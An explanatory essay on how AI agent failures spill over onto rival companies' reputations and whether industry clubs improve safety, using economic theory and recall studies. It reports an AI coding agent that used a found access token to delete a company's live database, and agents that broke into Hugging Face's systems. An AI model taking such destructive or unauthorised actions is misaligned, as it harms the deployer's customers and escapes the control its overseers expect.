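# Shared reputation among companies that deploy AI agents, and what industry self-regulation achieves

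## What is a shared reputation, and who deploys AI agents?

Companies in the same industry have a shared reputation when customers, investors and lawmakers judge each of them partly by what the others do. After a serious accident at one chemical maker, nuclear power operator or oil company, others in its industry have faced doubts, and sometimes new costs, over something they did not do. Some industries have responded by founding voluntary bodies that set rules for their members.

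Companies that make or use AI agents may be in a similar position. An agent can delete records, spend money or send messages without anyone approving the step, and several companies are usually involved with any one agent. When it does damage, outsiders often cannot tell which company was careless.

### Agents, developers and deployers

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little human direction. Most agents run on a large language model, the same kind of program that powers a chatbot. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) compares how a chatbot and an agent would help plan a holiday. The chatbot drafts an itinerary and waits for the next request, while the agent can go through the booking sites, compare prices with what the traveller is willing to pay, and buy the tickets with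 stored payment details. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) calls language models "copilots" and agents "autopilots".

The boundary of what counts as an AI agent is not sharp. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products. To be included, a system had to do most of a task without continuous input from the user and work towards a broad goal by choosing at least three steps of its own. It also had to be able to change things in its surroundings, not only read them, and handle new and loosely worded tasks. The products that qualified still vary a good deal in independence. Some stop for approval before a risky step, while others start when an email arrives and finish the job with nobody watching.

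The two kinds of company that matter most here are developers, which train the underlying models, and deployers, which put agents to work on real tasks. One company can be both, as OpenAI was in July 2026 when agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More often they are separate companies, and there are far fewer developers than deployers. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The exceptions mostly came from Chinese companies with their own models.

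Deployers, by contrast, come from many industries. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe examples at FedEx, Uber and Amazon. FedEx is building a workforce of agents for its logistics operation, with some agents managing or auditing others, and plans to have AI in more than half of its core workflows by 2028. Uber has a supervising agent that assigns tasks such as writing and charting data to more specialised agents. Amazon sells healthcare providers a service that writes clinical notes, and gives its own shoppers an agent that recommends and buys goods. Many other deployers are much smaller. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

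### One failure, several companies

A single mistake by an AI agent can involve several companies. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that sells software to car-rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor, which in this case ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its database with a hosting company called Railway. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the agent was working on a task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it deleted the live database. The deletion disrupted PocketOS and the car-rental businesses that depended on it.

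| Company | Part in the chain | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer | The model |
| Cursor | Software vendor | The coding agent built on the model |
| PocketOS | Deployer | The task, and the computer the agent worked on |
| Railway | Hosting company | The database, its backups and the rules for deleting them |
| Car-rental businesses | Customers | None of the above |

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had found an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The agent used it to send Railway one command to delete data, and Railway's system carried it out immediately. A person deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind,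 but commands sent directly by software had no such delay.

Abdelwahab and Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, placed the blame differently. Abdelwahab pointed to the agent, which nobody had told to delete a database and which treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. But he conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which level of access to pick, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that Crane wrote publicly of "systemic failures" by AI and digital service providers. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that he put more weight on the systems around the model than on what the model did. Crane noted that Railway kept the backups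 on the same storage volume as the live data, and that it had been encouraging customers to use coding agents. A critic of PocketOS could reply that the token was on its own user's machine. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

These explanations are all plausible and compatible with one another. A car-rental business that lost its software had no practical way to tell which were correct. Both news outlets put Claude in their headlines, although the dispute was largely about Railway's deletion rules. Because so many products are built on so few models, a failure at a little-known deployer can easily reach the public under a famous developer's name.

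Even the companies in the chain see only part of it. Many business agents come from platforms where customers assemble their own from ready-made parts. Staufer and colleagues call the result a "joint product" of the platform and the business user. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Outsiders have even less information. Staufer and colleagues looked for 240 items of safety information across the 30 products in the index and found nothing public on 135 of them. They found no sign of third-party testing for 23 of the products. Some of those companies may be very careful, but customers could not have learned this from what the companies had published.

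The law does not yet settle the matter either. Kolt considers it an open question who should pay when an agent does harm, and so do Genasci Smith and colleagues.

### The reputation commons

Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett, who study business strategy, called this situation a reputation commons in a 2002 book chapter, *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*. A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody owns, such as a fishery or a pasture. They argued that firms in an industry can share a reputation in much the same way. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, say that a reputation commons exists if one firm's actions change how observers judge another firm or the industry as a whole.

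A reputation commons is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on what outsiders can see. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, add that the problem disappears for any firm that can set itself apart from the rest, but they doubt that many can. Nike, Gap and Starbucks all suffered from public anger at working conditions in their industries, even though their own conditions were better than their competitors'.

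A spillover is the loss or gain that one firm's failure brings to firms that had no part in it. Those firms can gain because customers who leave one supplier may go to another. They can lose in more than one way, and the ways are easy to confuse.

Sometimes people lose trust in every firm of a certain kind, which is damage to a reputation commons in the strict sense. Barnett and King give the example of contaminated spinach in the United States, which hurt sales of all salad products, not only those from firms where inspectors found contamination.

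A government may also impose a rule or a charge on every firm in an industry, including those with good reputations, without thinking worse of any of them. When US officials could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, the government charged all chemical producers a fee towards the Superfund clean-up programme. Regulators sometimes write one rule for a whole industry simply because it is easier to administer, as with much US regulation of water pollution.

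A loss that falls only on the firm at fault doesn't involve a commons, however large it is. Barnett and King measured such losses after 92 accidents at US chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, all of which injured or killed someone. In the five days after an accident, the responsible company's shares fell on average about 1% below their expected value, and roughly another 2.6% if the accident killed an employee.

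The PocketOS case can illustrate each of these. If businesses had reacted by replacing Cursor with a competing coding agent, only Cursor would have been harmed, and the competitor would have gained. If they had stopped using all coding agents, careful vendors would have lost customers over a failure that was not theirs. If a legislature had required human approval for every deletion by an agent, the rule would have burdened all vendors, including any that customers still trusted completely.

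A careful firm can answer a general loss of trust by proving that it is careful, provided that outsiders can check the proof, but the same proof will not exempt it from a fee that every firm pays. The distinction also limits what most research on spillovers can show, because that research uses share prices. Investors will mark down a rival's shares whether they expect it to lose customers or to face new regulation, so a fall in price does not show which they expect.

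### Industry clubs, and the difference between safety and image

If no firm can protect the common reputation alone, firms may try to do it together. An industry club is a voluntary group of firms that accept common rules of conduct and share the credit for membership. Two of the best-known clubs were each formed after a disaster.

On 3 December 1984, poisonous methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The leak killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more. It was the deadliest industrial accident on record when Barnett and King wrote. The main US chemical trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership from 1990.

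In 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania left the American public with a deep and lasting fear of nuclear power. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Its founding chairman later said the operators had come to believe that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

A club of this sort may reduce the harm its members cause, by getting them to run their plants or their software more safely. It may also improve how outsiders see the industry. Reducing harm would normally improve the industry's reputation, because people have less to be angry about when there are fewer accidents. But Barnett and King describe several ways to improve reputation without reducing harm. Firms can pool their money for lobbying or television advertising. They can agree on a consistent message, and help a member put out reassuring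 information quickly after an accident. They can also explain their risks to the public in advance, so that people learn little that is new from an accident. Responsible Care began with this kind of outreach. Member firms held thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising.

None of this has to be dishonest. A town that has heard from the local plant what chemicals it stores is better informed, and perhaps better prepared. But giving residents a tour does not make the plant's equipment safer. Yue and Ingram report critics' argument that a club can work as a smokescreen, since firms can improve their reputation by impressing outsiders without changing how they behave.

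A club's success in improving its industry's image is therefore weak evidence that it has improved safety, and vice versa. Surveys, sales, share prices and the absence of new legislation all measure image. Measuring safety requires counting accidents, injuries or emissions, preferably for both members and comparable non-members, and from before the club existed. For example, if rivals' share prices fall less after each accident once an industry has founded a club, members may have become safer or investors may have become calmer, and we can't tell which from share prices alone.

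Firms take care partly because they fear customers, investors and regulators. If a club reassures those groups without changing what its members do, it weakens that pressure and the danger remains. Andrew King's research on Responsible Care found the financial benefit but no better conduct by members. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, he says scholars fear that such programmes in general may gain "undue credence" with regulators and others.

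The first question about AI agents is whether one company's failure harms other companies that deploy them, or only the companies that supplied and deployed the agent that failed. The second is whether the groups that firms in other industries formed to protect a shared reputation made anyone safer.

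## Why would one firm's failure cost its rivals, and why does that leave too little care?

Customers hear about only some of a supplier's failures, so they also judge it by what they know about similar firms. When one firm fails, its rivals therefore bear part of the loss, and the firm has less reason to prevent a failure than the industry as a whole does.

### How a group gets stuck with a bad name

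In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993), the economist Jean Tirole argued that a group's reputation matters when people can observe each member's conduct, but not reliably. A member would gain nothing by behaving well if nobody could see what it had done, and people would have no need to consider the group if they could see each member's conduct perfectly.

His main example is corruption, but the reasoning applies to any service that a customer has to take partly on trust. In each period a supplier meets a new customer, who offers either a valuable job or a minor one. A dishonest supplier can do more damage in the valuable job. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who do whichever is more profitable. The customer knows how common each type is. She may also discover that this supplier has cheated before, but a clean record could mean that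 nobody noticed the cheating.

Tirole showed that the same mix of suppliers can settle into either of two situations. In the good one, customers trust any supplier with a clean record, and opportunists stay honest to keep getting valuable jobs. In the bad one, customers suspect every supplier and offer only minor jobs. Since a clean record then brings no better jobs, opportunists cheat, which confirms the customers' suspicion.

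In the simplest version of the model, an opportunist in the good situation stays honest if

G < x × δ × (B − b)

Here G is the gain from cheating in one period, x is the chance that a customer finds out about past cheating, and B − b is how much more a supplier earns from a valuable job than from a minor one. The factor δ, which is below 1, is the weight the supplier gives to the next period compared with this one. Suppose the valuable job pays 10 more, customers find out half the time, and next year counts for 90% as much as this year. Honesty is then more profitable as long as cheating brings in less than 4.5 a year. An opportunist who could gain 3 by cheating therefore stays honest, but cheats in the bad situation, where nobody offers the extra 10.

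A single bad year can move a group from the good situation to the bad one. Tirole supposes that the temptation is briefly so large that every opportunist cheats, and then conditions return to normal. Those who cheated keep cheating, because doing it again adds little or nothing to their risk of discovery. Over time they leave and newcomers replace them. But customers cannot tell a newcomer from an older member whose cheating went unnoticed, so they distrust both. With the figures above, a newcomer who expects ten or more years of distrust does better by cheating from the start. Customers then continue to distrust the following year's newcomers, who make the same choice.

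A short crackdown fails for much the same reason, because one year of honesty is not enough to end the suspicion. Tirole offered this as an example, not a general law. In the published version of *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) wrote that newcomers may suffer from "an original sin of their elders", but he also derived conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

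The theory fits AI deployers only in part. Harm by an AI agent is usually an accident, not fraud, so the closest match to cheating is a firm's decision to skimp on precautions that customers cannot see. The theory also relies on customers being unable to recognise newcomers to explain why a group's bad reputation lasts, yet a company's founding date is public. But Tirole meant this assumption loosely, to say that customers do not know how many chances a supplier has had to misbehave, and few outsiders know how many agents a company runs or what those agents can access.

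When customers see almost nothing of how each member of a group behaves, the group has to discipline its own members. Tirole points out that a car buyer doesn't know who assembled the car, but the manufacturer can dismiss a worker who does the job badly. An industry has no employer who can dismiss a careless firm.

### How rivals lose business, and how they gain it

One firm's failure harms its rivals partly because people reasonably infer that the rivals may have the same problem. Barnett and King note that firms selling close substitutes tend to use similar processes, so news about one firm is some evidence about the others. If a flaw in the model contributed to the PocketOS deletion, customers of every other product that runs on that model learned something useful about the product they use.

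How much people infer from one firm's failure depends on how well they understand the technology. Barnett and King quote the psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber, who observed that a train wreck may kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because trains are familiar. A small accident at a nuclear waste store or a genetics laboratory can cause far more alarm, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. AI agents are new to most of the public, so even a small failure could cause wide alarm.

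Rivals also suffer when outsiders cannot tell good firms from bad ones. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, says outsiders need to be able both to judge how well a firm performs and to distinguish it from its competitors. Activists who can do both will target the worst polluters and may even reward the cleanest, while those who can do neither choose almost arbitrarily and may settle on a firm because it is large and visible. An executive at Amoco, a rival of Exxon, complained of having to "live with the sins of our brothers" after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in 1989.

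A careful firm often achieves little by publishing evidence about itself, because outsiders need comparable figures from its competitors to make sense of it. Lenox warns that openness may even attract criticism by giving activists more to examine. Yue and Ingram report that activists sometimes prefer to target responsible firms, which are more likely to give in.

Other losses affect every firm, regardless of what outsiders think of it. The Superfund fee on US chemical producers was one. Another followed the Bhopal disaster when, according to a trade press report that Barnett and King quote, underwriters became ready to refuse cover for anything associated with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public. An insurer that excluded all damage by AI agents from its policies would treat careful and careless deployers alike.

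However, rivals also gain customers who leave the firm at fault. The firms most exposed to suspicion are often the ones best placed to gain, because a similar product is also the easiest replacement. Yue and Ingram describe both effects among American breweries. When one state banned alcohol, breweries multiplied in neighbouring states. When too many nearby states had bans, the number of local breweries fell, because brewing itself had begun to look illegitimate. The net effect of an AI incident on other deployers likewise depends on whether the loss of trust outweighs the gain in customers, which only measurement can establish.

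### Why each firm takes too little care

An example with made-up figures shows how the shared loss weakens each firm's incentive to take care. Twenty companies deploy AI agents, and each has a 10% chance every year of an incident that costs the industry 100 in total. The firm at fault bears 30, and the other nineteen bear 70 between them, after counting any customers they gain. For 5 a year, a firm can cut its chance of an incident to 2% by taking precautions such as narrower access rights and human approval for risky steps.

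The precautions would save the firm an average of 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 a year, which is less than the 5 they cost, so the firm doesn't take them. But they would save the industry as a whole 0.08 × 100 = 8. If all twenty firms took them, together they would spend 100 and save 160, for a net gain of 60.

The figures below are one deployer's average yearly cost. They include the cost of its precautions, its own losses when it is at fault, and its share of the losses from other firms' incidents.

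| | Other 19 firms take precautions | Other 19 firms do not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm takes precautions | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| This firm does not | 4.4 | 10.0 |

Whatever the others do, the firm saves 2.6 by skipping precautions. So all twenty skip them and pay 10 each, although they would pay only 7 each if they were all careful. This is free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for, in this case a good common reputation.

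A penalty above 32.5 per incident would make precautions worthwhile. At 32.5, the loss to the firm at fault rises from 30 to 62.5, and 0.08 × 62.5 is exactly 5. The threshold is the same whether the firm pays a court, a customer or an industry body, though a body of competitors may have trouble imposing the penalty lawfully.

A firm will take precautions without the threat of a penalty if each incident drives away enough of its own customers to cost it more than 62.5. A company that owned ten of the twenty deployers would also take precautions, because much of the spillover would hurt its own businesses.

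Better public information, however, helps only if it shifts the loss onto the firm at fault. Suppose outsiders learn not to blame the other nineteen firms, but treat the careless firm no more harshly than before. The spillover disappears, but the careless firm still loses 30 per incident, so it still declines to pay for precautions.

All these figures leave out harm outside the industry, such as the harm to car-rental businesses that lost their software in the PocketOS incident. If each incident also caused 100 of uncompensated harm to outsiders, precautions at one firm would be worth 16 a year to society, twice their value to the industry. Even an industry that solved its free-riding problem could therefore take too little care.

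### When improving the image is cheaper than taking care

Suppose the twenty firms form an industry club, which can require precautions or pay for a publicity campaign. The campaign costs 20 a year in all and cuts each incident's spillover from 70 to 20, but it prevents no incidents.

| What the club chooses | Yearly spending | Losses from incidents | Total cost to members | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
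| Nothing | 0 | 200 | 200 | 2 |
| Precautions at every firm | 100 | 40 | 140 | 0.4 |
| Campaign | 20 | 100 | 120 | 2 |
| Both | 120 | 20 | 140 | 0.4 |

The campaign leaves members 80 a year better off and precautions only 60, so the club prefers the campaign. Once the campaign is running, an incident costs the industry only 50. Precautions at every firm would then save members 80 and cost them 100, so a club that already required precautions would drop them. Victims would suffer two incidents a year, as many as without the club and five times as many as with precautions.

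This result depends on the fact that a reputation can improve while conduct stays the same. Yue and Ingram point out that natural resources differ in this respect, since a fishery recovers only if the boats catch fewer fish. Barnett and King suggest that industry bodies may improve reputations without changing conduct, though they inferred this from share prices and did not measure the bodies' outreach.

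The club's choice would be different if any of several assumptions changed:

- **A weaker campaign.** If the campaign left a spillover of more than 30 per incident, precautions alone would be the cheaper choice.
- **Cheaper precautions.** At less than 4 per firm, precautions would be worth keeping even after a successful campaign.
- **Compensation for victims.** If members had to pay victims more than 12.5 per incident, on top of their other losses, the club would keep the precautions.
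- **Rare disasters.** A 1% chance that an incident becomes a disaster costing the industry more than 1,250, which no publicity could soften, would have the same effect.
- **Outside checks.** If the public believed the campaign only for firms that had passed an independent inspection, the club would have to pay for precautions to get any benefit from it.

The most doubtful assumption is that the campaign keeps working while the incidents continue. If a club had told the public that its members' agents were safe, it would lose credibility each time one deleted a database. It might do better by explaining the risks frankly, because people would already expect some accidents. Honest publicity could then keep weakening the pressure for precautions after false reassurance had stopped working.

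### Can firms solve the problem by cooperating?

The deployer in the table faces the kind of problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. He argued that unless a group is quite small, or has some means of coercion, rational and self-interested people "will not act to achieve their common or group interests." The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, was similarly pessimistic about people who are free to use a shared resource as they like, because each user keeps the whole gain from taking more but shares the damage with everyone else. His answer was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon." A penalty of 32.5 that all twenty deployers voted for would be coercion of this kind, and each would gain from it as long as it bound the others too.

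Competitors may not trust one another enough to hold the vote. Yue and Ingram describe how a 1995 scandal over a sweatshop in El Monte damaged the reputation of California's whole clothing industry. Some companies approached their main competitors about an alliance against sweatshops, but the talks failed because the competitors suspected a disguised attempt to gain an advantage.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, gave reasons for more optimism. She drew partly on laboratory games in which each player could keep some money or put it into a common fund that benefited everyone. Purely selfish players would contribute nothing, though people gave 40 to 60% of their money in a single game. Contributions fell when the game was repeated, and more than 70% of players gave nothing in a round they knew was the last. But contributions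 rose substantially when players could talk face to face, and many spent their own money to punish those who gave too little.

Ostrom concluded that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as enough others do, and her field research on fisheries, forests and irrigation systems supported this. She accepted that free riding is a temptation everywhere. In every self-governing group she knew of that had managed a resource for generations, the members watched one another and punished those who broke the rules. She disagreed with the pessimists about whether an outside authority had to do the watching and punishing.

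Companies may be less inclined to cooperate than the players in these games. Lenox argues that managers who sacrifice profit for the public good are likely to be fired by unhappy shareholders or lose their market to cheaper competitors. But he also cites work by the economists Segerson and Dawson showing that selfish firms may join a scheme if they expect it to collapse without them.

If ten of the twenty deployers agree to take precautions, each spends 5 and saves about 5.05, counting the spillovers it avoids from the other nine. If one leaves, the remaining nine spend more than they save, so each member has a reason to stay. Selfish firms can therefore cooperate, but only just. The ten members gain almost nothing, while the ten firms outside gain nearly 3 each without spending anything, and half the industry remains careless.

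The publicity campaign is much easier to fund. Five firms would together save 25 by spending 20, even if the other fifteen contributed nothing. A club can also check advertising contributions from its bank statement, whereas checking precautions requires access to a competitor's systems. On these figures, voluntary cooperation is more likely to produce a campaign than safer agents.

Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting self-governing groups tend to share. Three look achievable for AI deployers: a quick and cheap way to settle disputes, a government that lets the group make its own rules, and smaller groups organised within larger ones. Many small deployers that come and go would struggle with the other five.

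The first of those five is a clear boundary between members and outsiders. People in a fishing village know who fishes there, but any business can become a deployer by subscribing to a product. Successful groups also fit their rules to each member's circumstances and share costs in proportion to benefits. That is hard when deployers range from a global delivery company to a small supplier of car-rental software. A review step that takes little effort for FedEx could take up much of a small firm's working week.

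Successful groups also let most members help write the rules. Ostrom cites a study of 48 irrigation systems in India that found canals were in worse repair where farmers believed a local elite had made the rules. Small deployers could well see rules written by a few large AI companies in the same way.

Monitoring is probably the hardest condition to meet. Farmers on one canal can see who is taking too much water, but one deployer cannot see what access another has given its agents. Penalties also depend on monitoring. In the groups that Ostrom studied, a first penalty was often too small to make rule-breaking unprofitable, and worked mainly because the offender learned that others had noticed. Penalties then rose for repeat offenders, who might eventually have to leave the community. A deployer whose conduct nobody can see gets no warning of this kind. Expulsion from a club also doesn't stop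 a deployer from using agents, and Lenox notes that a firm can escape a voluntary scheme's penalties by leaving.

Ostrom suggests that the worst arrangement may be for outside authorities to impose rules but check compliance only weakly, because people then stop relying on their own norms and soon learn that they can cheat safely. She also lists rapid technological change among the threats to established groups, and reports that some groups broke up quickly in areas where many new people were settling. AI deployers face both fast-changing technology and many newcomers.

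The developers come much closer to meeting her conditions, since a few companies supply nearly all the models and can follow one another's products closely. But many of the precautions are outside their control. In the PocketOS case, the access token was on the deployer's machine and the deletion rules were the hosting company's.

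## How much have rivals lost after failures in other industries?

Researchers have measured how failures affected rivals in several industries, including chemicals, cars, toys and nuclear power. Most used share prices, which react within days, while some used sales. Rivals usually lost, with losses ranging from a fraction of a percent of a company's share price to about a third of its annual sales, but in some cases they gained.

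### How an event study works

An event study measures how far share prices depart from their expected path just after an event. Since shares move every day for all sorts of reasons, the researcher first works out how a company's shares normally move with the stock market as a whole:

expected return = a + B × market return

A return is the percentage change in price over a day. B measures how strongly the shares follow the market, and a is any steady drift of their own. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return.

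Suppose a chemical company's shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market, with no upward or downward trend of their own, and a competitor's plant explodes on Monday morning.

| Day | Market | Expected | Actual | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.2% | −0.8% |
| Tuesday | −1.5% | −1.8% | −2.1% | −0.3% |
| Wednesday | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| Total | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |

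The shares fell by 1.6%, of which 0.6 percentage points came from the fall in the market. The researcher attributes the remaining 1.0%, called the cumulative abnormal return, to the explosion. For a company worth $5 billion, that is a loss of $50 million.

In their study of chemical accidents, Barnett and King estimated a and B from about a year of trading before each accident, then added up the abnormal returns until the fifth day after it. A longer period would have included the effects of more unrelated news, but a shorter one might have missed part of the reaction, because the scale of an accident can take days to emerge, as it did at Bhopal.

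Even over five days, unrelated news makes small losses hard to detect. In Barnett and King's data, five-day abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points, so swings of several percent were routine. With that much variation, distinguishing a true loss of 1% from chance would require averaging nearly 400 independent cases.

The method also measures only how investors react to surprises. If they already expect a plant to have an accident every few years, the owner's shares may barely move when one happens.

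### Early findings on drugs, cars and nuclear power

Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985) was one of the first event studies to include rivals. According to Barnett and King's summary of the results, a recall by one drug company reduced the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals by 1%. Across 50 companies, even 1% could easily add up to more than the recalling company's own loss.

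When Ford or Chrysler recalled a model, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. This is hard to explain, because investors might reasonably have suspected General Motors of similar defects, but the other company had a known defect.

Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers: A Reexamination*. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, review six studies of recalls and share prices and list this as the only one that did not find a statistically significant fall. If the recalling car makers lost nothing measurable, there is little reason to trust the even larger loss reported at General Motors. This objection does not apply to the drug result, which does not depend on the car data.

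Hoffer and Reilly had themselves found spillovers in earlier work on car sales, which Freedman and colleagues also describe. They found that a recall reduced demand for the recalled model and for cars of a similar size from other manufacturers, but not for the recalling company's other cars. Buyers apparently cared more about what kind of car had the defect than about who made it.

Barnett and King cite a 1983 study by Hill and Schneeweis, which found that a portfolio of all US electric utilities lost value after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The portfolio included companies with and without reactors, so its overall fall does not show how well investors told them apart.

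The larger loss from Three Mile Island came later, and a few days of trading would have reflected it only if investors foresaw it. When Barnett and King wrote in 2008, US regulators had not approved any new nuclear plants since the accident. A company that had planned to build one lost the opportunity even if it ran its existing reactors well.

Rivals can lose even when no company has done anything wrong. In 1982 someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and several people died. Barnett and King cite an estimate by the economist Mark Mitchell that companies selling over-the-counter drugs lost $4.06 billion in value. The poisoner showed that a stranger could tamper with medicine on a shop shelf, so shoppers had reason to worry about other brands too.

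### What happened to sales

Share prices can fall because investors expect either fewer customers or more regulation, while sales figures show directly whether customers stayed away.

In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced 82 toy recalls, up from 38 the year before. Just over half were for lead, mostly in paint, compared with 13% in the previous three years. Lead damages the developing brain, and small children put toys in their mouths. Nearly all the recalled toys came from China, but so did nearly all toys sold in the United States.

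Freedman and colleagues found that manufacturers that had recalled nothing sold about 25% fewer infant and preschool toys at Christmas 2007 than in earlier years. They used sales data from January 2005 to December 2007 and compared the last three months of each year, because about half of all toy sales happen around Christmas and a recall in June might have no visible effect until December. The published version of the study, by Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), also reports large losses for these manufacturers.

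The companies with recalls did not always do worse. Mattel had 12 recalls in 2007, yet its Christmas sales fell by only 18%, compared with 25% for the whole market. Both figures are adjusted for toy sales at the start of each year. Parents avoided the kinds of toy Mattel had recalled, but not its other toys. Of the four leading manufacturers that had recalls, only RC2, which mostly made toy vehicles, lost more than the market did.

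This is a weak incentive to be careful, because a large company with many products can lose sales of one toy and keep most of its customers, while a small company that made no mistake loses a quarter of its Christmas sales.

Two of the best-known recalls show how much similarity matters. RC2 recalled Thomas the Tank Engine wooden trains and other items, and Mattel recalled Dora the Explorer figures. Several companies sold toys based on each character.

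| Toys | Maker | Change in Christmas sales, 2006 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas vehicles | RC2 (recalled) | −58.5% |
| Thomas vehicles | Other companies | −42.9% |
| Neither Thomas toys nor vehicles | Other companies | −21% |
| Dora figures and playsets | Mattel (recalled) | −53% |
| Other Dora toys | Mattel | Slight rise |
| Other Dora toys | Other companies | Rise of more than 40% |

*Figures from Freedman and colleagues, adjusted for sales in the first quarter of each year.*

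The Thomas toys looked much alike, so parents may have assumed that they shared the same fault, or may not have known which ones RC2 had recalled. The other Dora products included umbrellas and a toy kitchen, which nobody would confuse with a small painted figure. A child who wanted something with Dora on it could still have one, and the companies that made these products gained.

The main weakness of the 25% estimate is that the researchers had no comparison group of similar toys that the scare could not have affected. Freedman and colleagues say they cannot separate the scare's effect from other possible causes of the fall. But they point out that book sales held steady and video game sales rose by about 43%, so a general drop in consumer spending is an unlikely explanation. In a poll that October, 33% of American adults said they would buy fewer toys because of the recalls. Manufacturers'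 revenue probably fell by less than unit sales, because families switched to more expensive toys.

Congress then raised costs for the whole toy industry. A 2008 law cut the lead allowed in toy paint from 600 parts per million to 90, including for manufacturers that had never broken the old limit.

Freedman and colleagues tried an event study on 25 toy recalls, but 23 of them had another recall within the same 21-day period, so the researchers could not separate the effects of individual recalls. Between late May and the end of 2007, shares fell by 25.6% in toy companies with recalls and by 7.6% in those without. Investors seem to have recognised an industry-wide problem gradually, so an event study would have missed most of the decline.

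The evidence from the Volkswagen emissions scandal comes from a stronger study design. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates the effect on other German car makers using difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in a group that an event may have affected with the change over the same period in a group that it should not have affected, which removes trends common to both, such as a poor year for car sales.

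They also modelled how buyers choose between cars. They estimated that the scandal reduced the value buyers placed on the other German makers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and cut those companies' annual sales by 34.6%.

In an earlier version of their paper, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost US sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. That looks like well under a third of a year's sales for brands of their size, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its scale. They attributed most of the loss to damage to the reputation of German car makers, and some of it to buyers turning against diesel. They found that customers who switched from Volkswagen to another German brand offset only part of the loss.

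### When rivals gain

After one company fails, its rivals sometimes gain more customers from it than they lose through reduced trust. Larry Lang and René Stulz examined both effects in a 1992 event study of bankruptcies. On average, a bankruptcy reduced competitors' share prices, particularly if their shares had previously moved closely with the bankrupt firm's. But competitors gained in industries with only a few large firms and little debt. Surviving firms in such industries can expect to pick up most of the lost business and can afford to expand.

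Unlike an accident, a bankruptcy may close a supplier and force its customers to go elsewhere. But rivals have also gained from safety failures. *Product recalls and security prices* covers 1,460 recalls that US agencies announced between 1990 and 2014. Rivals' shares rose when the recalls were announced, though the gain was no longer statistically significant over the days that followed. The effects varied between industries, so a single average for all recalls means little.

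A rival can also use the time to improve its products. In *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, Stern found that American medical device companies developed new products more slowly after their own recalls and faster after a competitor's.

### Chemical accidents before and after Bhopal

All these studies cover failures in one period or average the results over several. Barnett and King asked whether the spillover in a single industry changed over time, first after a disaster and then after the industry formed a club.

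The study covered 735 companies with chemical operations in the United States between 1980 and 2000. The researchers searched newspapers and news agencies and found 359 possible accidents, some clearly irrelevant, such as chlorine burns at swimming pools. They could establish the date, severity, place and responsible company for 123. They then excluded 15 in which nobody was hurt, another 15 that coincided with other important company news, such as a change of leadership, and Bhopal, because it was so extreme. That left 92 accidents.

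For each accident, Barnett and King calculated the five-day abnormal return of every other company in the sample, which gave them 30,751 observations. They used regression, a statistical technique for separating several influences on the same outcome, to account for deaths, injuries, the size of the company at fault and the period. The figures below are for companies that had a plant in the same narrow line of business as the plant where the accident happened.

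| Period | Share of all observations | Loss after an average accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1984, before Bhopal | 4% | About 0.3% |
| 1985 to 1989, between Bhopal and Responsible Care | 17% | About 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000, with Responsible Care | 79% | Almost nothing |

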